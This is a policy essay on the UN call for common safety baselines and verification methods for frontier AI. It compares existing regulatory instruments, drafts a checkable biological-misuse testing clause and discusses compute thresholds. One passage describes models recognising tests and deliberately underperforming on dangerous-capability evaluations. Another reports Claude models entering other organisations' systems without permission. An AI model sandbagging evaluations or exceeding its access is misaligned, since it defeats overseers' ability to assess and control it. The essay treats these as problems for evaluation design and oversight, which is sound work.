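# Common baselines and common verification methods for frontier AI systems

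## What was called for in Geneva

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly United Nations meeting where governments discuss the control of artificial intelligence with companies, researchers and civil society groups. At the opening of the first meeting, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for "common baselines for frontier systems, common methods to evaluate and verify risks" (UN text of the speech, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). He also wanted countries to resolve together that AI systems with global reach must meet "standards worthy of global trust". A frontier system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the tools and safeguards it runs with. A baseline is the minimum that every covered developer or system must meet,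 whatever else a country adds.

Guterres made the request in one sentence and named no tests, deadline or body to do the checking. He argued that if countries share their ways of testing AI, assessing its dangers and deciding who answers for harm, "safety travels with the technology", whereas a patchwork of clashing rules raises costs and protects nobody. He was much more specific about children, proposing an AI Child Safety Pledge with three rules. The first is that no company should deploy a system children can access without child-specific safety testing and independent oversight. He proposed no such rules for frontier systems, so anyone who wants to act on the request has to work out what it would require.

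### Verifying risks and verifying systems

The next morning Rebecca Finlay, who leads the nonprofit Partnership on AI, restated the call while co-chairing a session on safe and trustworthy AI. In the UN's automatic transcript, *Thematic discussion 3*, she calls for "common methods to verify them". "Them" most naturally means the frontier systems, though it could mean the baselines. The two wordings would require different work, but Finlay was paraphrasing and the transcript garbles several names, so the pronoun is weak evidence of what was meant.

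Take a developer that says its new model gives no serious help in making a biological weapon. This is a safety claim, meaning a statement about a system's risk or safeguards that evidence could show to be true or false. (As worded it only just qualifies. Help for whom, a novice or a trained virologist? With the safeguards on, or after someone has stripped them out?)

Verifying the *risk* here would mean establishing how likely the model is to contribute to an attack. That depends on how many people want to carry one out, what materials they can get and what they could already learn elsewhere. Tests of the model can't determine those things, so scientists can estimate the risk but can't confirm it the way an inspector confirms a serial number. The UN's scientific advisers, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), wrote that AI is progressively lowering the expertise a person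 needs to develop and use bioengineered agents, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood.

Verifying the *system* is more tractable. An outsider with enough access could find out whether the model answers the dangerous questions, whether the filters are switched on in the version customers use, and whether that version is the one the developer tested. But a system can pass every check and still be dangerous, because the checks were the wrong ones. So no one can now deliver all that Guterres's wording would require, while Finlay's, taken alone, could leave a country with a well-inspected system and no idea whether it is safe. The workable course is to verify claims, by requiring developers to state what they believe about the risk precisely enough that it could be shown to be wrong, and having someone else check.

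Guterres's sentence has a second verb that Finlay's restatement lacks. Evaluation is testing a system to measure what it can do, what it tends to do or how well its safeguards hold. The developer in the example might put a few hundred questions about pathogens to the model and have biologists grade the answers. Or it might give one group of novices the model and another group only a search engine, and compare how far each gets with a harmless stand-in task. Verification means having someone other than the party making a claim check that it is true. An outside assessor would check whether the developer ran those tests, how hard its testers tried to draw out dangerous answers, and whether the results support the words "no serious help".

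An evaluation can be excellent even if nobody outside the developer checks it. If an assessor confirms that a developer ran a weak test exactly as described, that verifies the claim about the testing but adds no support to the claim about weapons.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses "AI verification" more broadly, to mean "assessing whether AI systems function as intended", and calls it an open challenge. That definition would allow a developer to verify its own system. The narrower definition is more useful because it rules this out, and the complaint behind the Geneva call is largely that developers assess their own systems.

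### Minimums, and rules that fit together

People in Geneva also used "baseline" loosely. Finlay asked for "a shared baseline of good practice", which combines two standards that a rule has to keep separate. Best practice is what the most careful developers do. For the biological weapon claim, it might be a months-long study with novices in a real laboratory, repeated by a second team from outside the company. A baseline might require only that every covered developer test for biological misuse before release and show the results to an independent assessor. An ordinary developer may fall short of best practice without breaking the rule, which requires only the baseline.

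According to Mila, the Quebec AI institute, the Panel's co-chairs used "common baseline" in another sense, to describe their report as a body of evidence that all governments can draw on. A shared set of facts would help governments choose minimum requirements, but it doesn't require developers to do anything.

Countries can also share baselines while keeping different laws. Interoperability means that they can use one another's evidence even where their rules differ. One country might ban the release of a model that fails a biological misuse test, while another might only require the developer to publish the result. Both could rely on the same test report, provided they agree on what the test was and who ran it. A facilitator from the World Intellectual Property Organization compared this to travelling with a laptop, where countries keep their own plugs and voltages and travellers use adapters.

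Matching different sets of AI rules is harder than the comparison with adapters suggests. In the same session, according to the United Nations transcript, Syed Ahmed of the technology company Infosys described trying to use AI to do this. He said the international standards body ISO uses "transparency" to mean that a model must be explainable, while the European Union's AI Act uses it to mean that a company must supply evidence and system logs. The intent is broadly the same, but a company could meet one requirement and fail the other. "Tested for biological misuse" could just as easily mean different things under different rules. Costa Rica proposed that countries start with a short list of shared terms and documents before the 2027 meeting.

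### What the Dialogue can and cannot do

The UN General Assembly created both the Dialogue and the Panel through resolution 79/325, which it adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025. According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page, the yearly meetings are for exchanging best practices, fostering common approaches and helping to ensure that AI governance reflects the priorities of all countries. The call for baselines belongs under the theme in the United Nations programme that covered "safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems" and the compatibility of national approaches. Other themes covered human rights, AI's social and economic effects, and the gap between countries that have the technology and those that don't.

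The resolution limits both bodies to the non-military domain. In the running example, the mandate covers a lone attacker who uses a chatbot to plan a biological attack, but not a government weapons programme that uses the same chatbot. The Panel has treated malicious uses of biology and chemistry as out of scope to the extent that they concern the military. A test of what information the model can provide would look much the same for the attacker and the weapons programme.

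Delegations from 163 countries came to Geneva, by the United Nations count. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a commentary by three legal scholars, gives nearly 170 states and more than 4,200 participants, while CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants. By any of these counts, most of the world's countries attended. This matters because 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the other major discussions of AI governance, according to UN trade and development figures that the Panel cites.

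Those delegations could not bind anyone, because the Dialogue has no power to set rules, inspect a developer or penalise a government. Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists unclear pathways to action among its concerns and says the Dialogue "remains exactly that: a dialogue". Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, presented this as a design choice, telling delegates that the Dialogue is "not a top-down platform" and that its purpose is to help differing national approaches work across borders. The legal scholars at EJIL: Talk! also see it as a place where existing schemes from bodies such as the G7 and the OECD can be brought together, not as a replacement for them.

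If that is right, a common baseline could emerge at the Dialogue, but its force would come from national law or from commitments that developers and governments make to one another.

### The Panel's evidence on testing

The Panel consists of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity, and its co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. It published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before the Dialogue, and the United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027. At the launch, a reporter from Al Jazeera asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to analyse models before release. According to the United Nations transcript of the briefing, Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work and damage its ability to supply evidence. Ressa said the prescribing would happen in Geneva, where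 states take part in the talks.

The states that met in Geneva could make recommendations but not impose requirements, and the Panel may only describe. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), who are outside the Panel, object in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the Panel leaves unresolved how it understands, secures and demonstrates its independence. It is fair to ask the Panel to resolve this, because its findings may end up supporting rules about independent checking.

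The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that companies largely design the safety tests for their own systems. Leading developers have begun to hold back models that cross internal risk thresholds, but they set those thresholds themselves, with no standard evaluation or external verification. Some laws require disclosure, but otherwise government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. The Panel concludes that without the kind of rigorous third-party assessment that medicines and aircraft go through, assurance of safety depends largely on developer goodwill. A government checking the biological weapon claim today would often have to rely on the developer's account of its own test.

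Suppose the government got the test itself. It would then meet a set of technical problems that make a good result hard to interpret:

- A model may have memorised the answers during training, so its score says little about similar questions it has not seen.
- Many tests have become too easy to tell a very capable model from a better one. By May 2026 the best models answered about 95% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science problems, up from 36% in 2023.
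- Models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested. They can also deceive. A model could therefore do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous abilities, either because a person told it to or by its own choice.
- Agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with tools and little supervision, behave in ways that tests of single answers miss. Tests built for agents have their own troubles with standardisation and with reproducing results.

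The first two problems mainly make models hard to compare. The third is more serious in the example because the error favours the developer. A model that conceals its knowledge of pathogens produces the same evidence as a harmless model from an honest developer. The Panel says that without reliable ways to detect such concealment, the systems under test can still manipulate traditional safety evaluations.

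The Panel thinks it would help to use tests in which a model has to carry out a task in a changing environment, though these cost more to build than question-and-answer tests and few organisations have paid for them. It also suggests methods for looking inside a model, such as a classifier that uses the model's internal activity to predict whether it is being honest. Outside assessors could use such a classifier on a closed model only if the developer gave them much deeper access than they usually get. The Panel also wants measurement to continue after a model is released.

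The Panel holds that evaluations should cover the deployed system, including its tools, environment and users, and not the model alone, which directly affects how a baseline should be worded. A model that refuses every question about pathogens when tested alone might behave differently once it can search the web and run code. Conversely, a company may sell a model with dangerous knowledge behind filters that work. But if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make it run), other people can retrain it and remove those protections, and the developer can do almost nothing about it. A government then learns very little from a claim that was true of the filtered product.

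Most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, and the Panel calls the institutions for independent assessment "embryonic". So common methods would matter most to governments that have to rely on tests run by others.

### What the co-chairs took up

The idea of a common test predates July. In January, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), from the Center on International Cooperation, a policy centre at New York University, proposed that the Dialogue aim for a roadmap whose first annex would be a common testing and evaluation framework for frontier models.

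The Dialogue's co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, released an 18-page summary on 8 September. Its abstract, on the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page, lists four areas of "emerging convergence". The first is that AI holds promise for development and has wide-ranging implications. The second is that gaps in computing power, data and skills persist and require investment. The third is human rights, particularly the protection of children. The fourth is that nobody can govern AI alone, so countries need stronger cooperation and "inclusive and interoperable approaches".

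None of the four mentions frontier systems, baselines, testing or verification. The closest is the word "interoperable", which reflects Guterres's worry about a patchwork of rules but not his remedy. His appeal on children fared better. In the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), Joris de Mooij identifies child protection as the recurring theme that stood out in the full summary. Finlay and Costa Rica both pressed for shared ways of checking safety, but the co-chairs did not count frontier testing among the main points on which participants were moving towards agreement. They also acknowledged that countries still disagree about what AI governance should cover, what should come first and which institutions should do the work.

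The second Dialogue meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and the Republic of Korea as co-chairs. They have a harder job than their predecessors. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), they must hold consultations between governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas", which will feed into a UN review of digital cooperation in September 2027. An agreed understanding would still not be binding, but governments would have negotiated it, whereas the 2026 summary was only what two ambassadors observed. Frontier baselines could be one of those priority areas, but so far nothing guarantees that they will be.

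## Choosing the minimum requirements

A government that wants to draft a frontier baseline before the New York meeting can borrow from many existing texts. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) puts the number of AI governance initiatives worldwide at 2,220 as of November 2025. Most have little to do with frontier systems, but seven sets of rules and promises place duties directly on the companies that build those systems.

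### What developers have promised or must obey

The oldest candidate for a common baseline is the Hiroshima code, a voluntary code of conduct that the G7 countries issued in October 2023. Its eleven actions include testing before and after release, reporting incidents, protecting a model's weights and publishing what a system can and can't do. Since February 2025 the OECD has run a reporting framework for the code, in which companies answer a standard set of questions about their practices and the OECD publishes the answers. The framework was updated in May 2026, around the time of a meeting of G7 technology ministers. But Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, note that the texts from the G7 leaders' meeting in June did not mention the Hiroshima process.

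In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to name the level at which a risk would become intolerable and to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. This is still the strongest promise any large group of developers has made, although each company picks its own level. Not every signatory met the deadline, and nobody had the power to penalise those that missed it. The commitments now matter mainly because later rules adopted their idea of a published safety framework.

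The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI was published in July 2025, and its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires developers of these models to evaluate them, reduce their risks, secure them and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that don't meet these duties. Following the code is one way to show compliance. A signatory must decide in advance how much risk it will accept, hold back a model that exceeds that level, and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model before release. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

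California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, tell the state about serious incidents and protect staff who report dangers. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows California's text closely. New York's legislature first passed a tougher bill that would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but it dropped that ban in negotiations with the governor.

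China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee revised in September 2025, is non-binding guidance. It lists risks, including loss of control over AI and help with weapons, and pairs them with technical and managerial measures. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed industry commitments to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, and disclose more about their safety work. Separate, binding rules require a company that offers a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion to carry out a security assessment and register with the regulator.

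The newest of the seven is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which President Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control in its two pages:

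1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone else and sees that problems get fixed.

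The text had no dates until 3 December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will "aim" to have a board committee review its compliance by the same day. There is no deadline for the auditors to complete any work.

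The Accord has no legal status. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers the Accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that it leaves the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The December dates don't resolve Wheeler's objection, because the standards due in January are internal and a company could meet the deadline with a weak standard.

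Companies continue to make voluntary pledges. In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the signatories of the Dumfries House Principles, ten points on responsible development. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the principles grew out of a meeting with King Charles III.

### Where the duties overlap

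In the table below, "yes" means that a developer must do something or has promised to. "Describe" means that a developer must publish how it handles the matter and follow what it publishes, but can choose the content. The China column combines the framework and the industry commitments.

| Duty | Hiroshima code | Seoul commitments | EU Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act | China | Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
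| Legal force | Voluntary | Voluntary | Backed by the AI Act | Law | Law from January 2027 | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Risk assessment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as monitoring |
| Testing before release | Yes | Yes | Yes | Describe | Describe | Yes | Not specified |
| Safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Describe | Describe | Yes | Yes |
| Security of model weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Describe | Describe | In general terms | Not specified |
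| Outside assessment | Encouraged | Where appropriate | Yes, with exceptions | Describe | Describe | Optional | Yes |
| Incident reporting | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Encouraged | To the company's board |
| Protection for staff | No | No | In part | Yes | No | No | No |
| Publication | Yes | Yes | Summaries | Yes | Yes | In general terms | No |

Risk assessment and safeguards are the only things that all seven require of developers in some form. Testing before release and the security of weights come close. Most also provide for publication and for reporting incidents to someone outside the company.

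All the texts mention outside assessment, but only the EU Code and the Accord make it a firm duty. The EU Code excuses a developer that can show its model is no riskier than one already assessed, or that can't find a qualified assessor. The Accord has the least legal force of the texts, yet it has some of the firmest wording on outside assessment, the duty that the Panel found most lacking. How much that wording matters depends on what the auditors get to see, and Trump told reporters at the signing that it is very hard for somebody to come in and get into these models.

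Unfortunately, protection for staff is the least common duty, even though it takes little to provide and helps with the others. When the developer holds nearly all the evidence about its own system, an employee may be the only person who knows that a safety claim is false. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff raised security concerns months before the breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and that the company ignored them. A law protecting those employees would have given them somewhere else to report their concerns, though it wouldn't have made managers listen.

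In most rows, a developer could satisfy all seven instruments by doing what the strictest one requires. But the instruments conflict over who can read the results. California requires a public report. Under the EU Code, regulators get the full report and the public may get a summary. Under the Accord, the reports go to the company's own board.

They also cover different dangers. California defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The EU Code lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. China's binding rules also cover politically forbidden content, which no Western government would accept as part of a safety baseline. Seven "yes" answers in a row for risk assessment therefore refer to seven different assessments.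 Nearly every list includes help with biological and chemical weapons and with cyberattacks, so a common baseline would sensibly start there.

### Requiring a process or a result

Most of the duties in the table require a process, such as having a safety policy, carrying out assessments or appointing a team. A baseline could instead require a result, for example keeping the chance of a catastrophe below some level, and let the developer work out how to achieve it.

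Process rules are much easier to check. An inspector can establish whether a policy exists, whether the team ran the tests listed in it and whether managers read the results before release. These checks don't require prior agreement on how dangerous the model is, which scientists understand poorly. Process rules also stay useful for longer, since a duty to keep a policy up to date still makes sense after the risks change.

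But a process can be followed faithfully and achieve nothing. Under SB 53, a developer could write a framework that tolerates a great deal of risk, publish it, obey every word and be within the law. (It couldn't lie about the risk, which is an underrated part of the statute. A ban on false statements turns everything in a company's framework into a claim that someone can test.)

A result rule avoids this problem because it requires the outcome people care about, and paperwork doesn't count toward meeting it. A developer that finds a cheaper way to be safe is free to use it. Aviation works partly like this. Designers of large airliners aim to keep catastrophic system failures to about one in a billion flight hours, and they can estimate whether they have succeeded because they know how often the parts fail.

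AI developers can't do the same calculation for a biological attack, because they have no record of failures and the outcome depends on the attacker. But they can measure something narrower, such as how often a model's filters fail. Suppose a baseline required that the filters fail less than once in 1,000 attempts to extract advice about pathogens. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Testers who make 3,000 attempts without a failure can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. They would need about three million attempts without a failure to show that it is below one in a million.

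The failure rate covers only attempts like the ones the testers made. An attacker searches for an attempt that works rather than sampling at random, and once he finds one, he can reuse it and post it online. An outsider can reproduce the failure rate, but it doesn't measure how likely an attack is.

The existing instruments combine the two approaches in different ways. The EU Code requires each developer to set its own level of acceptable risk and stay within it. New York's abandoned ban would have left the level to the courts, which routinely decide whether someone took an unreasonable risk. But courts usually decide after the harm has occurred, so a ban of that kind deters developers without establishing beforehand whether a particular model is safe to release.

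The Accord mostly requires processes, but it also requires one result, which is that companies ensure their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. This can be checked, at least after the fact, and Mascellino notes that Anthropic had already reported four cases of its Claude models getting into other organisations' systems without permission. The wording became looser in December. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies will announce a process for controls that monitor models so that they don't access systems "in unexpected ways". If testers expect a model to break out of its test environment and it does, the access is unintended but expected, so the later wording could excuse the incidents that led to the Accord.

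A workable baseline would require specific results where a test can measure them directly, such as how often a filter fails, and require processes for everything else. It should also require the developer to state its conclusion about the risk, so that even a developer that follows the process only as a formality has to make a claim that can be wrong.

### When one word covers several duties

Parties can agree on a duty and still disagree about what it means. In Geneva, Syed Ahmed gave the example of "transparency", which means explainability to ISO but logs and evidence to the EU. A certificate showing that a model can explain which factors led it to an answer wouldn't help a European regulator who is investigating an accident and needs to know what the system did on a particular day. Equally, a developer with perfect logs might have no idea why its model gives the answers it does.

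Ahmed simplified both documents, and the details make the problem worse. ISO's vocabulary standard for AI, ISO/IEC 22989, defines transparency and explainability separately. The AI Act puts logs under record-keeping, and uses "transparency" for the instructions that a supplier gives to the businesses using its system and also for telling people that they are talking to a machine. So the single word can refer to at least four duties:

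- explaining why a model gave a particular answer
- keeping a record of what the system did
- supplying documents about the system to a customer or regulator
- telling people that they are dealing with AI

California adds a fifth, because its "transparency report" is a public document about a new model.

In the United Nations transcript, Ahmed says that any AI model will produce a good first draft of the mapping, but the draft fails when somebody has to act on it. He suggests going two or three steps down to controls, which are the specific things a company does that an auditor can look for. The mapping then becomes a list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the developer keeps logs, along with details such as how long it keeps them and who can read them. An agreement written this way doesn't need to use the word "transparency".

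Japan's experience sounds more encouraging. Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, told the same session that Japan had been working with Singapore in particular to compare the Hiroshima framework with the framework for advanced AI used by ASEAN, the group of Southeast Asian countries. They found some gaps but many more commonalities. Iida attributed most of the gaps to social and cultural differences, and thought other pairs of countries could compare their frameworks in the same way.

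I would not read too much agreement into that. Iida gave no counts, and both frameworks are voluntary, so neither side had to ask whether meeting one would satisfy a regulator enforcing the other. Ahmed found the mapping easy for general actions such as "assess risks". The comparison shows that the two sides want similar things. A second round that broke one shared action down into controls would show whether a company could use the same evidence for both frameworks.

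### The proposal for a common reference baseline

Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's minister of science and technology, co-chaired the Geneva session on safety with Finlay. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), written after the session, they say they want the UN to draw up "a common reference baseline for safety" that would be based on human rights law and reuse existing texts. They list the OECD's AI principles, the Hiroshima code, the Seoul commitments, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, and the technical standards of ISO and the US standards institute NIST. Governments could then see the minimum regulatory requirements and decide what to add. They also suggest that a few countries pilot joint test environments, where regulators supervise a system before its wide release, and publish what they learn.

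This is more achievable than a new treaty. Bogantes Zamora explained the reasoning in Geneva, saying that the world doesn't need more AI principles but "a common way to prove they're being implemented". Camelli and de Mooij proposed something similar in January, with shared risk categories in one annex and minimum documentation and disclosure requirements in another.

In the same article, Bogantes Zamora and Finlay write that new systems should be released only after independent testing against agreed thresholds, but none of the documents they list requires this. The Seoul commitments let each company choose its own thresholds and involve outsiders where appropriate, and the Hiroshima code only encourages independent testing. The list also omits the EU Code and SB 53, which are backed by law. A baseline compiled from the listed documents would therefore leave out Bogantes Zamora and Finlay's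 own first rule. Somebody would have to add it, and governments would fight over that addition.

### Would one standard sink to the lowest level?

The United Arab Emirates' science and technology adviser raised a common objection in Geneva, saying that a single standard risks becoming a lowest common denominator that could also harm innovation and national interests. If 190 countries must agree, the country that wants the weakest requirements can veto anything stricter, and developers can then cite the weak standard as proof that they are safe.

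New York offers some evidence for this. Its legislature passed a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, but the final law dropped the ban and moved to California's weaker approach. As a result, companies got two similar laws instead of two different ones.

Leonardo Cervera Navas, who represented the EU's data protection authority, replied with the example of civil aviation. He argued that flying is safe because the same rules apply whether a passenger boards in Kabul or New York. Kabul is a poor example. In 2010, the EU banned every airline certified in Afghanistan because it did not trust Afghan regulators to enforce those rules. But the ban supports a better version of his argument, which is that a shared minimum doesn't stop countries from being strict. In aviation, they may demand more than the minimum and can refuse entry to airlines that fall short of it.

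Without a common floor, countries would not all have high standards. In its Geneva statement, the EU warned of a race to the bottom, and Amandeep Singh Gill told delegates that developers may move to places with weaker oversight. The UAE's adviser herself ended by recommending deliberate compatibility in the few components that matter most to most countries, which is close to a baseline.

In practice, too, the minimum could be fairly high, because there are few frontier developers and several already answer to the stricter regimes. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the Seoul commitments, the EU Code and the Accord. Showing other governments the evidence they already prepare for the EU would take them little extra work. This argument is weaker for Meta, which rejected the EU Code, and for Chinese developers that don't sell in Europe. Still, drafters will set a higher minimum if they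 start from what leading developers already do than if they start from what every government already requires.

### A clause that someone could check

Many existing texts would express the duty to test for biological misuse in something like these words: "Developers should conduct appropriate testing for biological risks before deployment." No inspector could ever find a breach of that. What counts as appropriate, and which version must the developer test? A checkable clause might read as follows:

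> This clause applies before a covered developer first gives a frontier system to customers, or to more than 100 of its own staff. The developer must state in writing whether the system helps people without training in biology to complete the tasks in Annex A more often than a search engine does, and by how much. It must run the comparison in Annex B on the version it will release, with the tools that users will have, once with safeguards on and once with them off. It must also make 3,000 attempts, drawn from the set in Annex C, to get past the safeguards, and record how many succeed. An independent assessor must receive all the records, confirm that the tested version is the one for release, and choose at least a tenth of the attempts to repeat. Before release, the developer must publish its statement, the results and the assessor's conclusion on whether the evidence supports the statement,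 but it may withhold details that would help an attacker. The developer must repeat these steps before it changes the model's weights, tools or safeguards in a way that Annex D lists.

Each paragraph gives an inspector something to check. The limit of 100 staff is arbitrary but easy to verify, and without a limit of this kind a developer could avoid the clause by keeping its most dangerous model in-house. Running the comparison with safeguards off shows what an attacker would gain by removing them. Letting the assessor choose which attempts to repeat makes it risky for the developer to report only the favorable ones.

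The clause requires a check to be completed, but it doesn't require a good result or government approval of the release. This was partly a concession to the United States. Under the executive order that Trump signed in June, developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access before release. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance. The US government might still dislike a compulsory assessor, but it would have less to object to than under a licensing scheme.

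A country that wants to go further could use the same published evidence to ban any system that gives an untrained person too much help. It would first have to set a number for that limit, which is deliberately left blank in the clause.

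## Setting the thresholds

The biological testing clause applies to "a covered developer" and leaves blank the level of help at which a country could forbid release. To fill those gaps, governments have to decide which models a baseline covers and how dangerous a model must be before its developer has to hold it back. Setting the coverage line too low makes a developer of harmless models do some unnecessary testing, while setting the danger level too high means a dangerous model is released. The test for coverage can therefore be crude, as long as it errs towards including too many models.

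### Counting operations

Most laws decide coverage by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips carry out while training a model. A developer can estimate this number before training starts, and nobody has to agree first on what counts as dangerous. For an ordinary language model the estimate is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the values inside the model that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. The 6 comes from the work the chips do for each token. They multiply each parameter by another number and add the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. They then work backwards to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and for those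 N counts only the fraction in use.

Meta published both numbers for Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights it released in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

The EU's AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", which brings the Act's strictest duties. California's SB 53 applies only to models above 10²⁶. A company that released a model between the two thresholds would have to complete a full risk assessment under the EU law but would have no duties for that model under SB 53.

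California's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations now misses many of the models it was meant to cover. On 4 December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer operations than this to train, including some that advanced the frontier. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure, reports McCandlish as saying that using the 10²⁶ threshold alone had left the Hugging Face breach outside the rules. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that the count includes the later stages of training. Anthropic's largest models may still be above the threshold, since McCandlish said only that most were below it.

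There were earlier signs of this. Willison (2025) quotes a note by Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, saying Anthropic had told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶-operation model but that future ones would be much bigger. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute in its main training stage than its predecessor. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, which let developers build more capable models with the same number of operations.

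Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. Outsiders can't check that belief, since the other laboratories keep their figures secret, but a company that asks for a rule likely to cover more of its own models deserves some credit. The lower threshold is still only a temporary fix, because capable models will fall below 10²⁵ too if algorithms keep improving.

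### What the count leaves out

Even the best training-compute threshold would miss some dangerous models, because developers and users can make a model much more capable with little additional training compute.

One way is distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. Suppose a developer trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens generated by a frontier model. By the formula, this takes 3.6 × 10²³ operations, less than a twentieth of the EU's threshold, but the small model may gain abilities that took far more computation to create in the large one.

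Computation at the time of use doesn't count either. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and they generally do better on hard problems when they write more. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would spend about 8 × 10¹⁶ operations on 100,000 tokens of working. Repeating that a thousand times would leave the training total unchanged. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that governments were writing laws on the assumption that more capable AI would come from larger training runs, just as companies were turning to this kind of reasoning.

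Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, adds almost nothing to a model's total compute. Training the Llama model on ten million more tokens would take about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a millionth of the original run, and researchers have removed models' refusals with far less than that. SB 53 counts fine-tuning toward a model's total, but such a small addition makes no difference. Giving a model tools such as web search or a laboratory's ordering system requires no training.

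Compute is still useful. Nobody can yet train a frontier model from scratch on a trivial budget, so a large count is good evidence that a model is worth examining, though a small count doesn't reliably show that a model can be skipped.

### Revenue, ability and a secret test

California's SB 53 also uses revenue, reserving its heaviest duties, including publishing a safety framework, for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This exempts universities and start-ups from those duties, and it is the easiest of these tests to verify because accountants already audit revenue. But it would also exempt a well-funded laboratory that built a very capable model, used it only in-house and sold nothing. Revenue is a reasonable guide to how much paperwork a company can afford, but not to whether its model is dangerous.

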